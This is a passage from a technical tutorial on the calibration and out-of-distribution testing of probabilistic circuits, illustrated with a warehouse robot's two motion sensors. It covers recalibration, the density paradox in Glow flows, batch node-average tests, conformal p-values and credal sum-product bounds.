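Naive Bayes often benefits from recalibration. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) applies beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, because naive Bayes can be overconfident when its independence assumption is violated. *Probability Calibration Trees* fits separate corrections in different regions of the input data. With naive Bayes, this method did at least as well as Platt scaling on every dataset and usually better than isotonic regression.

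Recalibrated answers may still contain little information. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) recalibrated language models' confidence that their code would work. The Brier score fell substantially, but the new probabilities were hardly better than always quoting the model's overall success rate.

### What recalibration costs a circuit

All of a circuit's answers come from one joint distribution, so they fit together. Recalibrating a single query can break this. Suppose the engineer corrects Q's answer after a double alarm to 0.50 and leaves the rest alone. Q still gives these answers:

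- If A fires, B fires with probability 0.50.
- If A fires and B stays silent, a person is present with probability 0.10.
- If A fires and B's reading is unknown, a person is present with probability 0.50.

The corrected answer and the first two items imply that, when A fires, the probability of a person is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30. The third item gives 0.50. No joint distribution can produce all four answers, so a planner that combines them could reach different conclusions depending on the order of its calculations.

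A simpler version of the problem arises when engineers correct a classifier's probabilities one class at a time. If the corrected probabilities for three classes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, they add up to 1.2. The methods in *CalArena* that work this way then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which changes the first from 0.5 to 0.42 and may undo some of the correction. For a circuit with thirty variables, rescaling one set of answers would not repair all the others.

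Linking B to A inside the circuit avoids this because it corrects the joint distribution, so every answer changes consistently. If the engineer cannot change the circuit, the corrected number is best used only for the decision it was fitted to, not as input to further queries.

### Calibration after the data change

A correction can also stop working when the world changes. After restocking moves into the robot's shift, the true probability of a person given a double alarm is 0.79. The recalibrated answer of 0.50 is off by 0.29, while the original 0.90 is off by 0.11.

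Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real changes of this kind, such as new medical scanners, different patient populations and new locations for wildlife cameras. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single models, the most reliable way to improve calibration on shifted data was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration cases, about one for every ten ordinary cases. This probably helps by making the corrected answers less confident.

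The improvement often came with worse calibration on the original kind of data. Methods designed for shifted data did not consistently beat simpler ones. Averaging several models helped, especially when the researchers recalibrated each model first, but adding the texture pictures then often made the results worse.

The auditor still has to repeat the test after a change. In the busier aisle, about 300 new camera-checked records would include 100 double alarms. The frequency measured on those 100 would be within about 0.08 of 0.79, close enough to reject both the old answer and the recalibrated one.

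## Why a high density does not mean a familiar input

The warehouse can change without anyone telling the auditor, and camera records come in slowly. She might try to detect changes with the circuit, which computes the exact probability of any set of readings. She could then reject improbable readings as out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data.

Screening by probability fails even in the aisle. If the wire to B breaks, A fires and B stays silent, which never happens in the log. Q gives that pair of readings a probability of 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09. A double alarm also gets 0.09, so no threshold can reject the broken wire and keep the double alarm. A circuit with a link between the sensors would solve this by giving the broken wire's readings a probability of zero. With more variables, though, screening can fail even when the model is perfect.

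### The likeliest record almost never occurs

Suppose a hundred independent sensors each fire 10% of the time, and the model has this exactly right. The most probable record is a hundred zeros, meaning no sensor fires, which has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A particular record with ten ones has probability 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰, so the record of zeros is 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times as probable. But 17 trillion different records have exactly ten ones, and together they account for 13% of what the sensors produce. About 94% of records have between 5 and 15 ones.

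Suppose the logger fails and writes only zeros. The model assigns each of these records the highest probability it gives any record, so a screen that rejects improbable records would accept them all.

The entropy is the average of −log P over all records, here 32.5 nats (natural-log units). Information theorists call the records whose −log P is close to this average the typical set. A record with ten ones has a −log P of 32.5, so it is in the set, while the record of zeros has a −log P of only 10.5 and is far outside it. As the number of independent sensors grows, nearly all the records that occur fall in the typical set.

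The same happens with continuous quantities. For 1,000 independent readings, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the log-density at distance r from the centre is r²/2 below its peak. Since r² is a sum of 1,000 squares that each average 1, it is nearly always close to 1,000, so typical points lie about 500 nats below the peak, at a distance of about 31.6. Points less than half as far out have a much higher density, but halving the radius divides the volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the chance of drawing one is below 10⁻¹³⁸.

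*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bell curve centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet samples from the curve never look like it.

### One set of boxes, three densities

A density also depends on how someone chose to record the data. Suppose the warehouse handles cubic boxes whose sides are equally likely to be any length between 10 and 100 cm.

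- Recorded by side length, every box has the same density.
- Recorded by volume, the largest boxes have a hundredth of the density of the smallest.
- Recorded by how many fit on a metre of shelf, the largest have a hundred times the density of the smallest.

The boxes are the same each time, and so is the accuracy of the model. But a screen on density would reject large boxes in the second case and small ones in the third. The reason is that re-recording x as f(x) divides the density by the slope of f, so density falls wherever the new scale spreads points apart. (Changing centimetres to inches is harmless to the ranking, because the slope is the same everywhere.)

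Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that with unlimited data, the verdict on an input should not depend on how the input is recorded, but they prove that it can depend on this completely. For any density that is positive throughout a convex region, changing how a single coordinate is recorded can put the points in almost any order of density. Another such change makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, so every point is typical and checking for typicality doesn't help either.

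In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the white pixels fall within such a small range of colour values that their density equals that of the black ones, so a test that flags low-density pixels would flag only the dark grey ones.

A circuit with continuous leaves has this problem in full. A circuit over yes/no variables avoids it because its states have probabilities, and renaming a state doesn't change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories is still somewhat arbitrary. In the world, the state "nobody there, no alarms" has probability 0.81. If the log also recorded which of a hundred equally common temperatures the aisle had at quiet moments, each of those states would have probability 0.0081, so a quiet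 aisle would look rarer than a person setting off both alarms.

### House numbers among the animals

Many researchers used to expect that a good enough density model could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a neural network that turns an image into random noise through reversible steps, which lets it calculate the image's density exactly. Because this calculation is exact, as it is with a circuit, solver error can't explain a strange result.

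They measured density in bits per colour value, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the log density of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image. It was higher at every stage of training, and averaging five separately trained models made no difference. Images of a single flat colour had an even higher density, at 0.59 bits per colour value (fewer bits mean a higher density). Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher densities to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

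People usually summarise such results by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) quotes a later measurement of 0.064 for Glow on animals against house numbers. Other kinds of detectors exceed 0.90 on the same task.

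### Why the house numbers win

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations. One is that house numbers are simply less varied. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. If the unfamiliar inputs come from a distribution R, then

(average log Q on familiar inputs) − (average log Q on unfamiliar inputs) = KL(R‖Q) − KL(P‖Q) + entropy of R − entropy of P

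Here KL(R‖Q) is the KL divergence with R in place of P. For the dead logger and a perfect model, the right-hand side is 10.5 − 0 + 0 − 32.5 = −22, so the zeros score 22 nats higher, the same factor of 3.5 billion as before.

If low entropy is the cause, adding randomness to the house numbers should reverse the order. When Kim and Yoon added random noise, AUROC rose to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. Conversely, Nalisnick and colleagues found that fading images towards grey raises their density, and that house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less.

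But the identity holds for any model, so it doesn't explain why KL(R‖Q) is too small to make up for the difference in entropy. If the model had learned what animals and vehicles look like, KL(R‖Q) should be very large for house numbers.

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2020 that this happens because flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in all photographs. A flow should then do better when given features that summarise an image's content instead of raw pixels, and Kim and colleagues report that Kirichenko's group found this. In Kim and colleagues' own tests on such features, a flow beat the other neural detectors on nine of ten image and text datasets, although its AUROC on the house-number dataset was only 0.58. The noise experiment also fits this explanation, because noise disturbs the relations between neighbouring pixels while it raises entropy.

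A third explanation, from Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues in 2024, is geometric. Images that can vary in only a few directions lie close to a thin sheet, and a model can assign a very high density there while giving the sheet almost no total probability. If so, unfamiliar images that get a high density should have a low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which they can vary. Kim and colleagues quote estimates of 7 or 19 for house numbers and 11 or 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on the method. These estimates fit the explanation, but they describe whole datasets, not the model's density around a single image.

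Finally, the model may be wrong. Lily Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that photographs of animals and of house numbers don't overlap, so a perfect model would give the house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the premise, since even slight noise in the images makes the two sets overlap. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) also attributes the problem to the model, and describes a fitted bell curve that peaks at 0, where real data hardly ever fall. This happens, for example, if half the data lie near −1 and half near +1.

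Models with a better fit are often no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though one might expect them to be if error were the cause. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted a mixture of bell curves to image features, then deliberately worsened the fit in steps and found that detection improved at each one. They also trained flows of several sizes on photographs of faces, and those with higher likelihoods were not consistently better at spotting CIFAR-10 images.

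Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, compared Glow after 250 rounds of training with earlier versions of itself. Using raw density, a CIFAR-10 model told its own images from traffic signs with an AUROC of 0.63 after 50 rounds and 0.55 at the end. Most of their tests used another score, based on how strongly an input would change the network's weights:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Partly trained | Fully trained |
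|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.541 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet32 | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.999 |

Partial training usually did as well or better, but it did clearly worse in the last two rows. The early version came from a different round for each dataset, so part of its advantage may come from choosing a favourable round.

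None of this rules out model error. Training and held-out scores measure fit only on familiar images, so a model can improve its scores while staying just as wrong about house numbers. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns that a failed density test is not clear evidence of a bad model, and the dead logger example shows why. The cause is still disputed, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations.

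### The probability that an input is new

Li and colleagues object to using density at all to judge whether an input is familiar. The auditor wants the probability that an input comes from a new source. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how probable the input is under both the new source and the familiar one, but a density model provides only the probability under the familiar source.

She can do the full calculation for the dead logger. A dead logger always produces a record of zeros, while a working one does so with a probability of 1 in 38,000. If one record in 10,000 comes from a dead logger, a record of zeros has about a 79% chance of being one of them. This chance is high even though the record has a high probability under the model, because its probability under the fault is much higher.

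For an unknown fault, she has nothing to replace that certainty with. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and new data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data separates the two with an AUROC of 0.855. A terrible model, centred on −10, gets 0.921, because it gives lower density to readings further right and the new data happen to lie on the right. If the new data were centred on −2 instead, the terrible model would get 0.079, while the perfect one would still get 0.855.

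The example shows that a better fit does not guarantee better detection, but it gives no reason to prefer a bad model. The terrible model is better at detection only if someone already knows where the new data will be, and in that case a model of the new data would be more useful.

### What the repairs assume

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues rejects inputs whose density is too high or too low. It averages the −log density over a batch of inputs and compares the result with the average on the training data. Batches of held-out data show how large a difference chance would produce.

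With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It fails when two sources have the same average density. For a Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost exactly the same density as faces, so no threshold could separate them. The test would also miss a fault that left ten of the hundred sensors jammed on and the other ninety dead, because every record would have exactly ten ones and look typical.

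A likelihood ratio divides an input's density by its density under a second, background model. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues trained their background model on corrupted inputs so that it would learn the general statistics of the images but not their content. The ratio doesn't depend on the units of the data, because re-recording the data in different units changes both densities by the same factor. But Le Lan and Dinh stress that the background model is a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like. A uniform background, for instance, ranks inputs the same way as the raw density.

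Joan Serrà and colleagues noticed that simple images get high densities. In 2020 they proposed correcting for complexity by combining an image's density with its size after compression by a standard program such as PNG. Le Lan and Dinh treat a compressor as another background model, which makes this correction a likelihood ratio too. The correction assumes that the compressor captures the part of the density unrelated to familiarity, which is plausible for photographs but harder to justify for a table of sensor readings.

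Another proposal penalises inputs on which several separately trained models disagree, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its reported performance.

Kim and Yoon turned their noise experiment into a detector. It uses an existing network, trained on a large image collection, to compare each test image with the training images. The less similar the image is to its closest match, the more noise the method adds before Glow computes the density. With this noise added, familiar images generally had higher densities than unfamiliar ones in all ten pairs of datasets they tried. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave Glow only the noise. In that version, the amount of noise is Glow's only information about the image, so recognising familiar images depends on the existing network. The method therefore assumes that a network of this kind exists for the auditor's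 data.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that most of these repairs still reduce an input to one or a few numbers. But a circuit computes a value at every node.

### Tables are different from photographs

The evidence so far comes mostly from images, while an auditor of a circuit is more likely to have a table of readings. Kim and colleagues tested whether the paradox also appears in tabular data. For each of the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection, they trained a simple flow on half of the normal records and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They scored each record by its raw density and compared this method with 13 other detectors.

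The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the runner-up had 0.836. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, about yeast (0.465). Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so the dataset is probably just hard. Plain density also did better overall than the typicality test.

No dataset met Kim and colleagues' formal criterion for the paradox, but the criterion is strict. It requires most of the other detectors to beat the flow, and in the main analysis every detector that does so must win by more than 0.3. The count of datasets below 0.5 is easier to interpret, and it is still very low, at one in 47.

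They give two reasons for the difference. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and they prove that, under certain conditions, the disadvantage from low entropy can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test this, they reduced images to fewer components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10, AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. The flow still usually gave house numbers the higher density, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

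The other reason is that columns in a table usually depend on each other less than neighbouring pixels do. Kim and colleagues divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of columns or pixel values, and got at most 2% for images and between 39% and 81% for the four tables they list. A warehouse log full of copied alarms would have a ratio closer to that of the images, since five copies of one detector vary in only one way. Kim and colleagues make a similar exception for genomics, where tables can be very wide and have strongly correlated columns.

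So a low density is a reasonable warning sign for an auditor with a few dozen fairly independent columns. The experiment used flows, but the two reasons concern the data and should apply to circuits as well. But the warning is not strong. If the scores of normal and anomalous records follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.858 means that a threshold that flags 5% of normal records catches about 45% of anomalies. With one anomaly per hundred records, only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

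The benchmark is also little reassurance about faults that make records simpler, such as the dead logger, but the auditor can look for those directly. A record of a hundred zeros should turn up once in 38,000 records, so two in a row would be a reason to check the logger.

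## Testing whether new data fit the circuit

Density alone is a weak test of familiarity, so the auditor might instead flag inputs for which the circuit gives uncertain answers. This would work if unfamiliar inputs led to uncertain answers, as they would if circuits were as well calibrated as many researchers assumed. They based that assumption mainly on the circuits' exact inference, but an experiment by Ventola and colleagues provides evidence against it.

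### Confident answers about unfamiliar photographs

They trained a circuit to read the digits in photographs of house numbers. For each image they computed the entropy of the ten digit probabilities, which is highest when all ten are equal, and flagged the image if the entropy exceeded a threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the house numbers, they flagged only 24% of the images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

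Exact arithmetic can easily produce such confidence. To classify an image, the circuit compares the image's density under each digit. If one digit's log density is higher by 0.01 for each of the 3,072 colour values, the total difference is about 31, which gives odds of about 20 trillion to one. These odds only compare one digit with another, and the image may not show a digit at all.

The next table gives the share of unfamiliar images flagged, averaged over all thresholds. CIFAR-100 and CINIC contain pictures of animals and objects.

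| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| Circuit with the repair described below | 64.6% | 66.1% | 81.8% |
| Small neural network | 56.0% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| Small neural network with random dropout | 80.8% | 95.9% | 80.5% |

The plain circuit did worse than a small neural network, which cannot do exact inference over a joint distribution. Another neural network, LeNet, did worse still, at 3% to 17%. These averages ignore false alarms, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The repair also improved the trade-off between false alarms and misses. At its best threshold, the plain circuit rejected 28.7% of house numbers and missed 21.8% of LSUN images. With the repair, it rejected 13.2% and missed 10.2% at a middling threshold.

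### Leaving out parts of the circuit

A circuit's weights are estimates, but an ordinary query treats them as certain. Ventola and colleagues blame the overconfidence on this. Their repair builds on Monte Carlo dropout, a method from neural networks that runs a model many times, leaves out random parts each time, and measures how much the answer varies. Their version, tractable dropout inference (TDI), gets the mean and variance of the circuit's output in a single pass from the leaves upwards:

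- A leaf has its usual value and a variance of zero.
- A product's mean is the product of its inputs' means. Its variance is the product of (variance + mean²) over the inputs, minus the product of mean².
- A sum keeps each input with probability q. Its mean is q times the usual weighted sum. If the inputs are independent, its variance is q times the total of weight² × (variance + (1 − q) × mean²).

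Suppose the robot's circuit keeps each input of its sum with probability 0.9. For a double alarm, the weighted inputs are 0.081 and 0.009. The sum's mean is 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.081² + 0.009²), which gives a standard deviation of 0.024. If the wire to B breaks and only A fires, the two inputs swap values, so the mean and standard deviation stay the same. TDI therefore can't distinguish the broken wire from a double alarm.

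Ventola and colleagues don't apply dropout to the class weights in their classifiers. Q's only sum mixes the two classes, "person" and "no person", so if we did the same, Q's variance would be zero for every reading. Q's error is a missing link between the sensors, and dropout can't vary that link because it only varies parts the circuit has.

The method has other limits. The user has to choose the dropout rate, which was 0.1 for house numbers and 0.2 for handwritten digits. When two products share parts lower in the circuit, there is no general formula for their covariance, so the user must know the structure, use bounds or ignore the covariance. TDI only approximates the mean and variance of the digit probabilities, because these probabilities are ratios. The experiments covered classification, including rotated and corrupted images, and Ventola and colleagues list density estimation as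 future work.

The small neural network with dropout also outperformed the repaired circuit on two of the three collections and nearly matched it on the third. The improvement comes from accounting for uncertainty in the weights. This takes less computation with the circuit because its structure lets TDI use one pass instead of the hundred the network needed.

### Comparing averages at every node

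The auditor can learn more from a batch of records than from one. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026) describe each record by its likelihoods at many nodes of the circuit. They average each node's likelihood over the batch and compare the result with the average that the circuit implies:

distance = √(sum over nodes of (batch average − average under Q)²)

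Even a batch drawn from Q would differ from these averages by chance, so the test needs a threshold. For a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and a batch of T records, it is

threshold = √((V + 1.645 × √(2W)) / T)

V is the total of the nodes' variances under Q. W is the sum of the squares of all entries in their covariance matrix.

If the variables are discrete and every product splits them according to the same tree, the circuit gives the averages, V, and W exactly. To get one node's average, the computer multiplies the circuit by the part below that node and adds up the result. The covariances take more work, but the computer has to calculate them only once.

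In the robot's case, new records contain alarm readings but not H, so the circuit sums H out. The test uses leaves and sums, the combination that worked best in the paper's comparison.

1. When both sensors are silent, A's two leaves give 0.1 and 0.9, B's two leaves give the same, and the sum gives 0.73. For any other pair of readings, the sum gives 0.09.
2. Under Q, both sensors are silent with probability 0.73. The sum's average is therefore 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.09 = 0.557. Each sensor's leaves average 0.244 and 0.756.
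3. V is 0.459 and √(2W) is 0.500, so the threshold is √(1.281 / T), or 0.113 for a batch of 100.

In ordinary records from the aisle, where nothing has changed, the leaves' averages match because Q has the right probabilities for each sensor alone. But both sensors are silent 82% of the time, so the sum averages 0.82 × 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.09 = 0.615. Even a very long log would be at a distance of 0.058 from Q.

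### False alarms on the model's data and on real data

On batches drawn from Q, the robot's test gives a false alarm about 7% of the time. This exceeds 5% because the formula assumes that the squared distance follows a bell curve, and with so few nodes its distribution is lopsided. On ordinary records from the aisle, the rate depends heavily on the batch size:

| Records per batch | False alarms on ordinary aisle data |
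|---|---|
| 30 | 11% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 400 | 64% |
| 450 or more | 100% |

A larger batch has less random variation, so the threshold falls in proportion to 1/√T. The gap between Q and the aisle stays at 0.058, so once the batch is large enough, the threshold drops below it and the test rejects everything.

Bhumika and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used five public data tables, trained each circuit on one class of records, such as healthy motors, and treated other classes as unfamiliar. They also tested handwritten digits.

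| Records per batch | False alarms, circuit's own data (tables) | False alarms, real data (tables) | Unfamiliar batches detected (tables) | False alarms, real data (full-size digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 6.6% | 8.6% | 98.7% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 17.8% | 100% | 82.3% |

The nominal false-alarm rate was 5% throughout. The exactly computed threshold gives roughly that rate on data drawn from the circuit, but nothing guarantees it for real data. Lowering the nominal rate helps only partly. With batches of 2,500 records, cutting it from 10% to 1% reduced false alarms on real tables from about 62% to 39%.

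Alternative tests did worse, with false-alarm rates between 43% and 81% on the real tables at 1,000 records. Maximum mean discrepancy, a general method for comparing two samples, had the highest rate, though it detected unfamiliar batches almost as well as the node test. TDI's uncertainty score detected 78.5% of unfamiliar batches and plain density detected 77.4%, so dropout seems to add little outside classification.

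The detection rates for small batches are less certain. In the paper's comparison of node types, the test detected 37% of unfamiliar batches of ten using leaves and sums together. That is about half the rate in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The unfamiliar records also came from entirely different classes, so the results are weak evidence of how well the test would detect a subtler change.

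### What a false alarm can reveal

If the test keeps rejecting held-out records from the training source, the circuit doesn't match that source. For the full-size digits, the circuit's own samples looked fragmented and noisy, which is consistent with the 82.3% rejection rate. When Bhumika and colleagues shrank the digits to 7 × 7 pixels, which are easier to model, the rate fell to 17.8%.

The gap at a node also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between Q and the aisle, because every likelihood in the test lies between 0 and 1. From the gap of 0.058, the auditor can conclude that this distance is at least 0.058, apart from sampling error. (The actual distance is 0.18.) Unlike the lower bound from held-out log-likelihood, this one needs no rival model.

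A small gap proves much less, because different distributions can have the same averages at every node in the test. If the auditor had used only the leaves, Q would have passed with a batch of any size, because only the sum reflects the relation between A and B.

A very large batch may also trigger an alarm over a misfit too small to matter. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Liu and Briol, 2024) therefore presents a test of whether the data are close enough to the model, rather than whether they match it exactly. The test subtracts a tolerance from the measured distance before comparing it with the threshold, and the paper shows how to set that tolerance from the share of corrupted records the user will accept. The test uses a different distance from the auditor's and applies to continuous data, but the auditor could use the same idea.

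In the aisle, a tolerance of 0.058 would remove nearly all the false alarms in large batches, but it would also hide some real changes. If an installer gives B its own detector, with the same error rates as A's, the aisle matches Q perfectly and the distance falls to zero. A test centred on Q would then miss the change, with or without a tolerance. The auditor can avoid this by comparing new batches with the node averages of real held-out records, where the sum averages 0.615.

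### Testing one record at a time

Sometimes the robot has to decide whether to trust a single reading. *Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach, Skryagin et al., 2026) uses a circuit to compute an exact p-value for each record, which is the probability, under the circuit's distribution, of a record at least as unusual as this one. The method combines p-values from individual nodes into one at the top. Wittelsbach and colleagues report that it also shows when the circuit has failed to capture its dataset.

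A p-value computed from the model can be misleading if the model is wrong. A simple test ranks the alarm readings by their probability under Q. It gives the broken wire a p-value of 0.27, because three of the four possible readings have a probability of 0.09 each. A p-value of 0.27 doesn't look suspicious, even though the sensors never disagree in the real log.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study p-values based on real records instead:

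p-value = (1 + number of held-out records at least as unusual) / (1 + number of held-out records)

If a new record comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time, however bad the circuit is. This limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test catches faults. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 held-out records in the proportions that P predicts, and she scores how unusual a record is by its probability under Q. The record from the broken wire ties with the 180 double alarms, so its p-value is 181/1,001, or 0.18. To catch the fault, she needs a better score, such as whether the sensors agree, which gives that record a p-value of 1/1,001.

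The 5% is also an average over the sets of held-out records she might have collected. The true rate varies from set to set, and Bates and colleagues give its distribution. A nominal 5% test usually has a true rate between 1.6% and 9.9% with 100 held-out records, and between 3.7% and 6.4% with 1,000.

According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), unnoticed faults in the held-out records usually make the p-values too large, so the test misses real outliers. If the faulty records look less unusual than the normal ones, false alarms can increase instead.

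Fisher's method, a common way to combine single-record p-values into a batch test, assumes that the p-values are independent. Here they aren't, because they all depend on the same held-out records. If those records are unrepresentative, all the p-values shift together. Bates and colleagues prove that when the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 20.5% of the time. By their formula, the rate is about 5.8% when the batch is a tenth the size of the held-out set. They also provide a correction for larger batches.

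An auditor who wants a list of suspicious records to inspect can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a cutoff based on all the p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that in this setting the procedure still keeps the average share of false alarms on the list below a chosen level.

### Setting up the test

Bhumika and colleagues designed their test for cases where no real held-out data are available. An auditor who has such data can keep the test's node likelihoods and replace its threshold.

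1. Set aside held-out records from the shifts and seasons in which the robot will work. Remove known faults, then split the records into two parts.
2. Compute each node's average over the first part. These averages replace the ones computed from the circuit.
3. Cut the second part into batches, measure each batch's distance from those averages, and set the threshold so that 5% of the batches exceed it. Use consecutive stretches of the log, because neighbouring readings are often alike and the formula for the threshold assumes that they are independent.
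4. Repeat this for several batch sizes. Test each size on simulated faults, such as a dead sensor, and choose one that catches the important faults soon enough.
5. After an alarm, rank the nodes by the gap between their new and old averages, and see which variables the top nodes cover.

The third step takes a lot of data. A reserve of 10,000 records yields only 100 separate batches of 100, so only five batches determine where the 5% threshold lies.

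The batch size affects both how soon an alarm comes and how often false alarms occur. If B goes dead and always reads silent, the test detects the fault in every batch of 30 or more, even with the original threshold. With one reading a minute, batches of 30 would reveal the fault within an hour, but a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 2.4 false alarms a day. Batches of 100 would cause about 0.7 a day, but the first batch containing only readings from after the fault might not be complete until more than three hours after it.

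Ranking the nodes then points to the faulty sensor. When B is dead, each of its leaves differs from its old average by 0.144, while A's leaves and the sum match theirs. If the auditor had kept the averages computed from Q, the sum would also be off by 0.058, but that gap would come from Q's original error, not from the fault.

Bhumika and colleagues tried such a ranking on images. They took a circuit trained on the digits 0, 6 and 7 and gave it a batch of 8s. When they compared the 8s with the 0s, the top nodes covered the centre of the image, where an 8 has a stroke and a 0 doesn't. They call these rankings cues, not causal explanations, partly because nodes can cover overlapping sets of variables. A dead sensor and a cut cable would produce the same ranking, so someone still has to inspect the hardware.

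## Putting a range on the answer and correcting it with real data

An auditor who distrusts the circuit may still need a number to act on. She can turn the 0.90 into a range by letting the circuit's weights vary, or correct it with a sample of checked cases. A range needs no new data, but it covers only the errors its author allowed for.

### Letting the weights vary

*Credal Sum-Product Networks* (Mauá, Cozman and colleagues, 2017) extends sum-product networks, a kind of probabilistic circuit, by giving each sum a set of permitted weights instead of one fixed list. ("Credal" refers to sets of probability distributions.) Every permitted choice of weights gives an ordinary circuit. The lower and upper answers to a query are the smallest and largest that any of these circuits would return.

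A single pass from the leaves upwards finds each bound on the probability of an event. For the lower bound, each product multiplies the lower bounds of its inputs, and each sum uses the permitted weights that make its total smallest. If the weights have simple upper and lower limits, the smallest total comes from putting as much weight as possible on the smallest input, then on the next smallest, and so on.

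Suppose the engineer is unsure how often someone is in the aisle and puts that probability between 0.05 and 0.20. The probability of a double alarm is 0.81 when someone is in the aisle and 0.01 when no one is. The overall probability of a double alarm then has a lower bound of 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.05 and an upper bound of 0.20 × 0.81 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.17.

A conditional query is harder because its two marginals must use the same weights. Dividing the largest probability of "person, both alarms" by the smallest probability of "both alarms" would give 0.162 / 0.05 = 3.24, which is impossible. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* gets around this by guessing a value μ and finding the smallest possible value of

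(1 − μ) × Q(person, both alarms) − μ × Q(nobody, both alarms)

If the smallest value is above zero, every permitted circuit gives an answer above μ, so the next guess for μ can be higher. For the robot, the smallest value reaches zero at μ = 0.81, so the lower bound is 0.81. The upper bound is 0.95.

The paper covers deterministic circuits that split their variables according to one tree. For these, the bounds depend on whether the circuit uses any of its parts in more than one place:

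| Query | No shared parts | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | Exact range | Exact range |
| One variable given evidence | Exact range | Range may be too wide |
| Does the most probable state stay the same for all permitted weights? | Exact | "Yes" is reliable, "no" may be wrong |

Shared parts can make the range inexact because the algorithm may give the same part low weights along one route and high weights along another, which no single circuit can do. The algorithm can record its choices and check for such conflicts. If there are none, the range is exact. Otherwise, a brute-force search can find the exact range, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of conflicting parts.

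Mauá and colleagues prove that bounding a conditional average is NP-hard for circuits in general. It becomes feasible when the quantity being averaged depends on only one variable and no sum or product in the circuit feeds into more than one other node. They note that most algorithms for learning a circuit's structure produce circuits of this form.

### Choosing how far they may vary

A common choice is ε-contamination, which replaces a sum's weights w with (1 − ε)w + εv, where v can be any list of weights that total 1. With ε = 0.05, the robot's weight of 0.1 for "person present" can be anything from 0.095 to 0.145.

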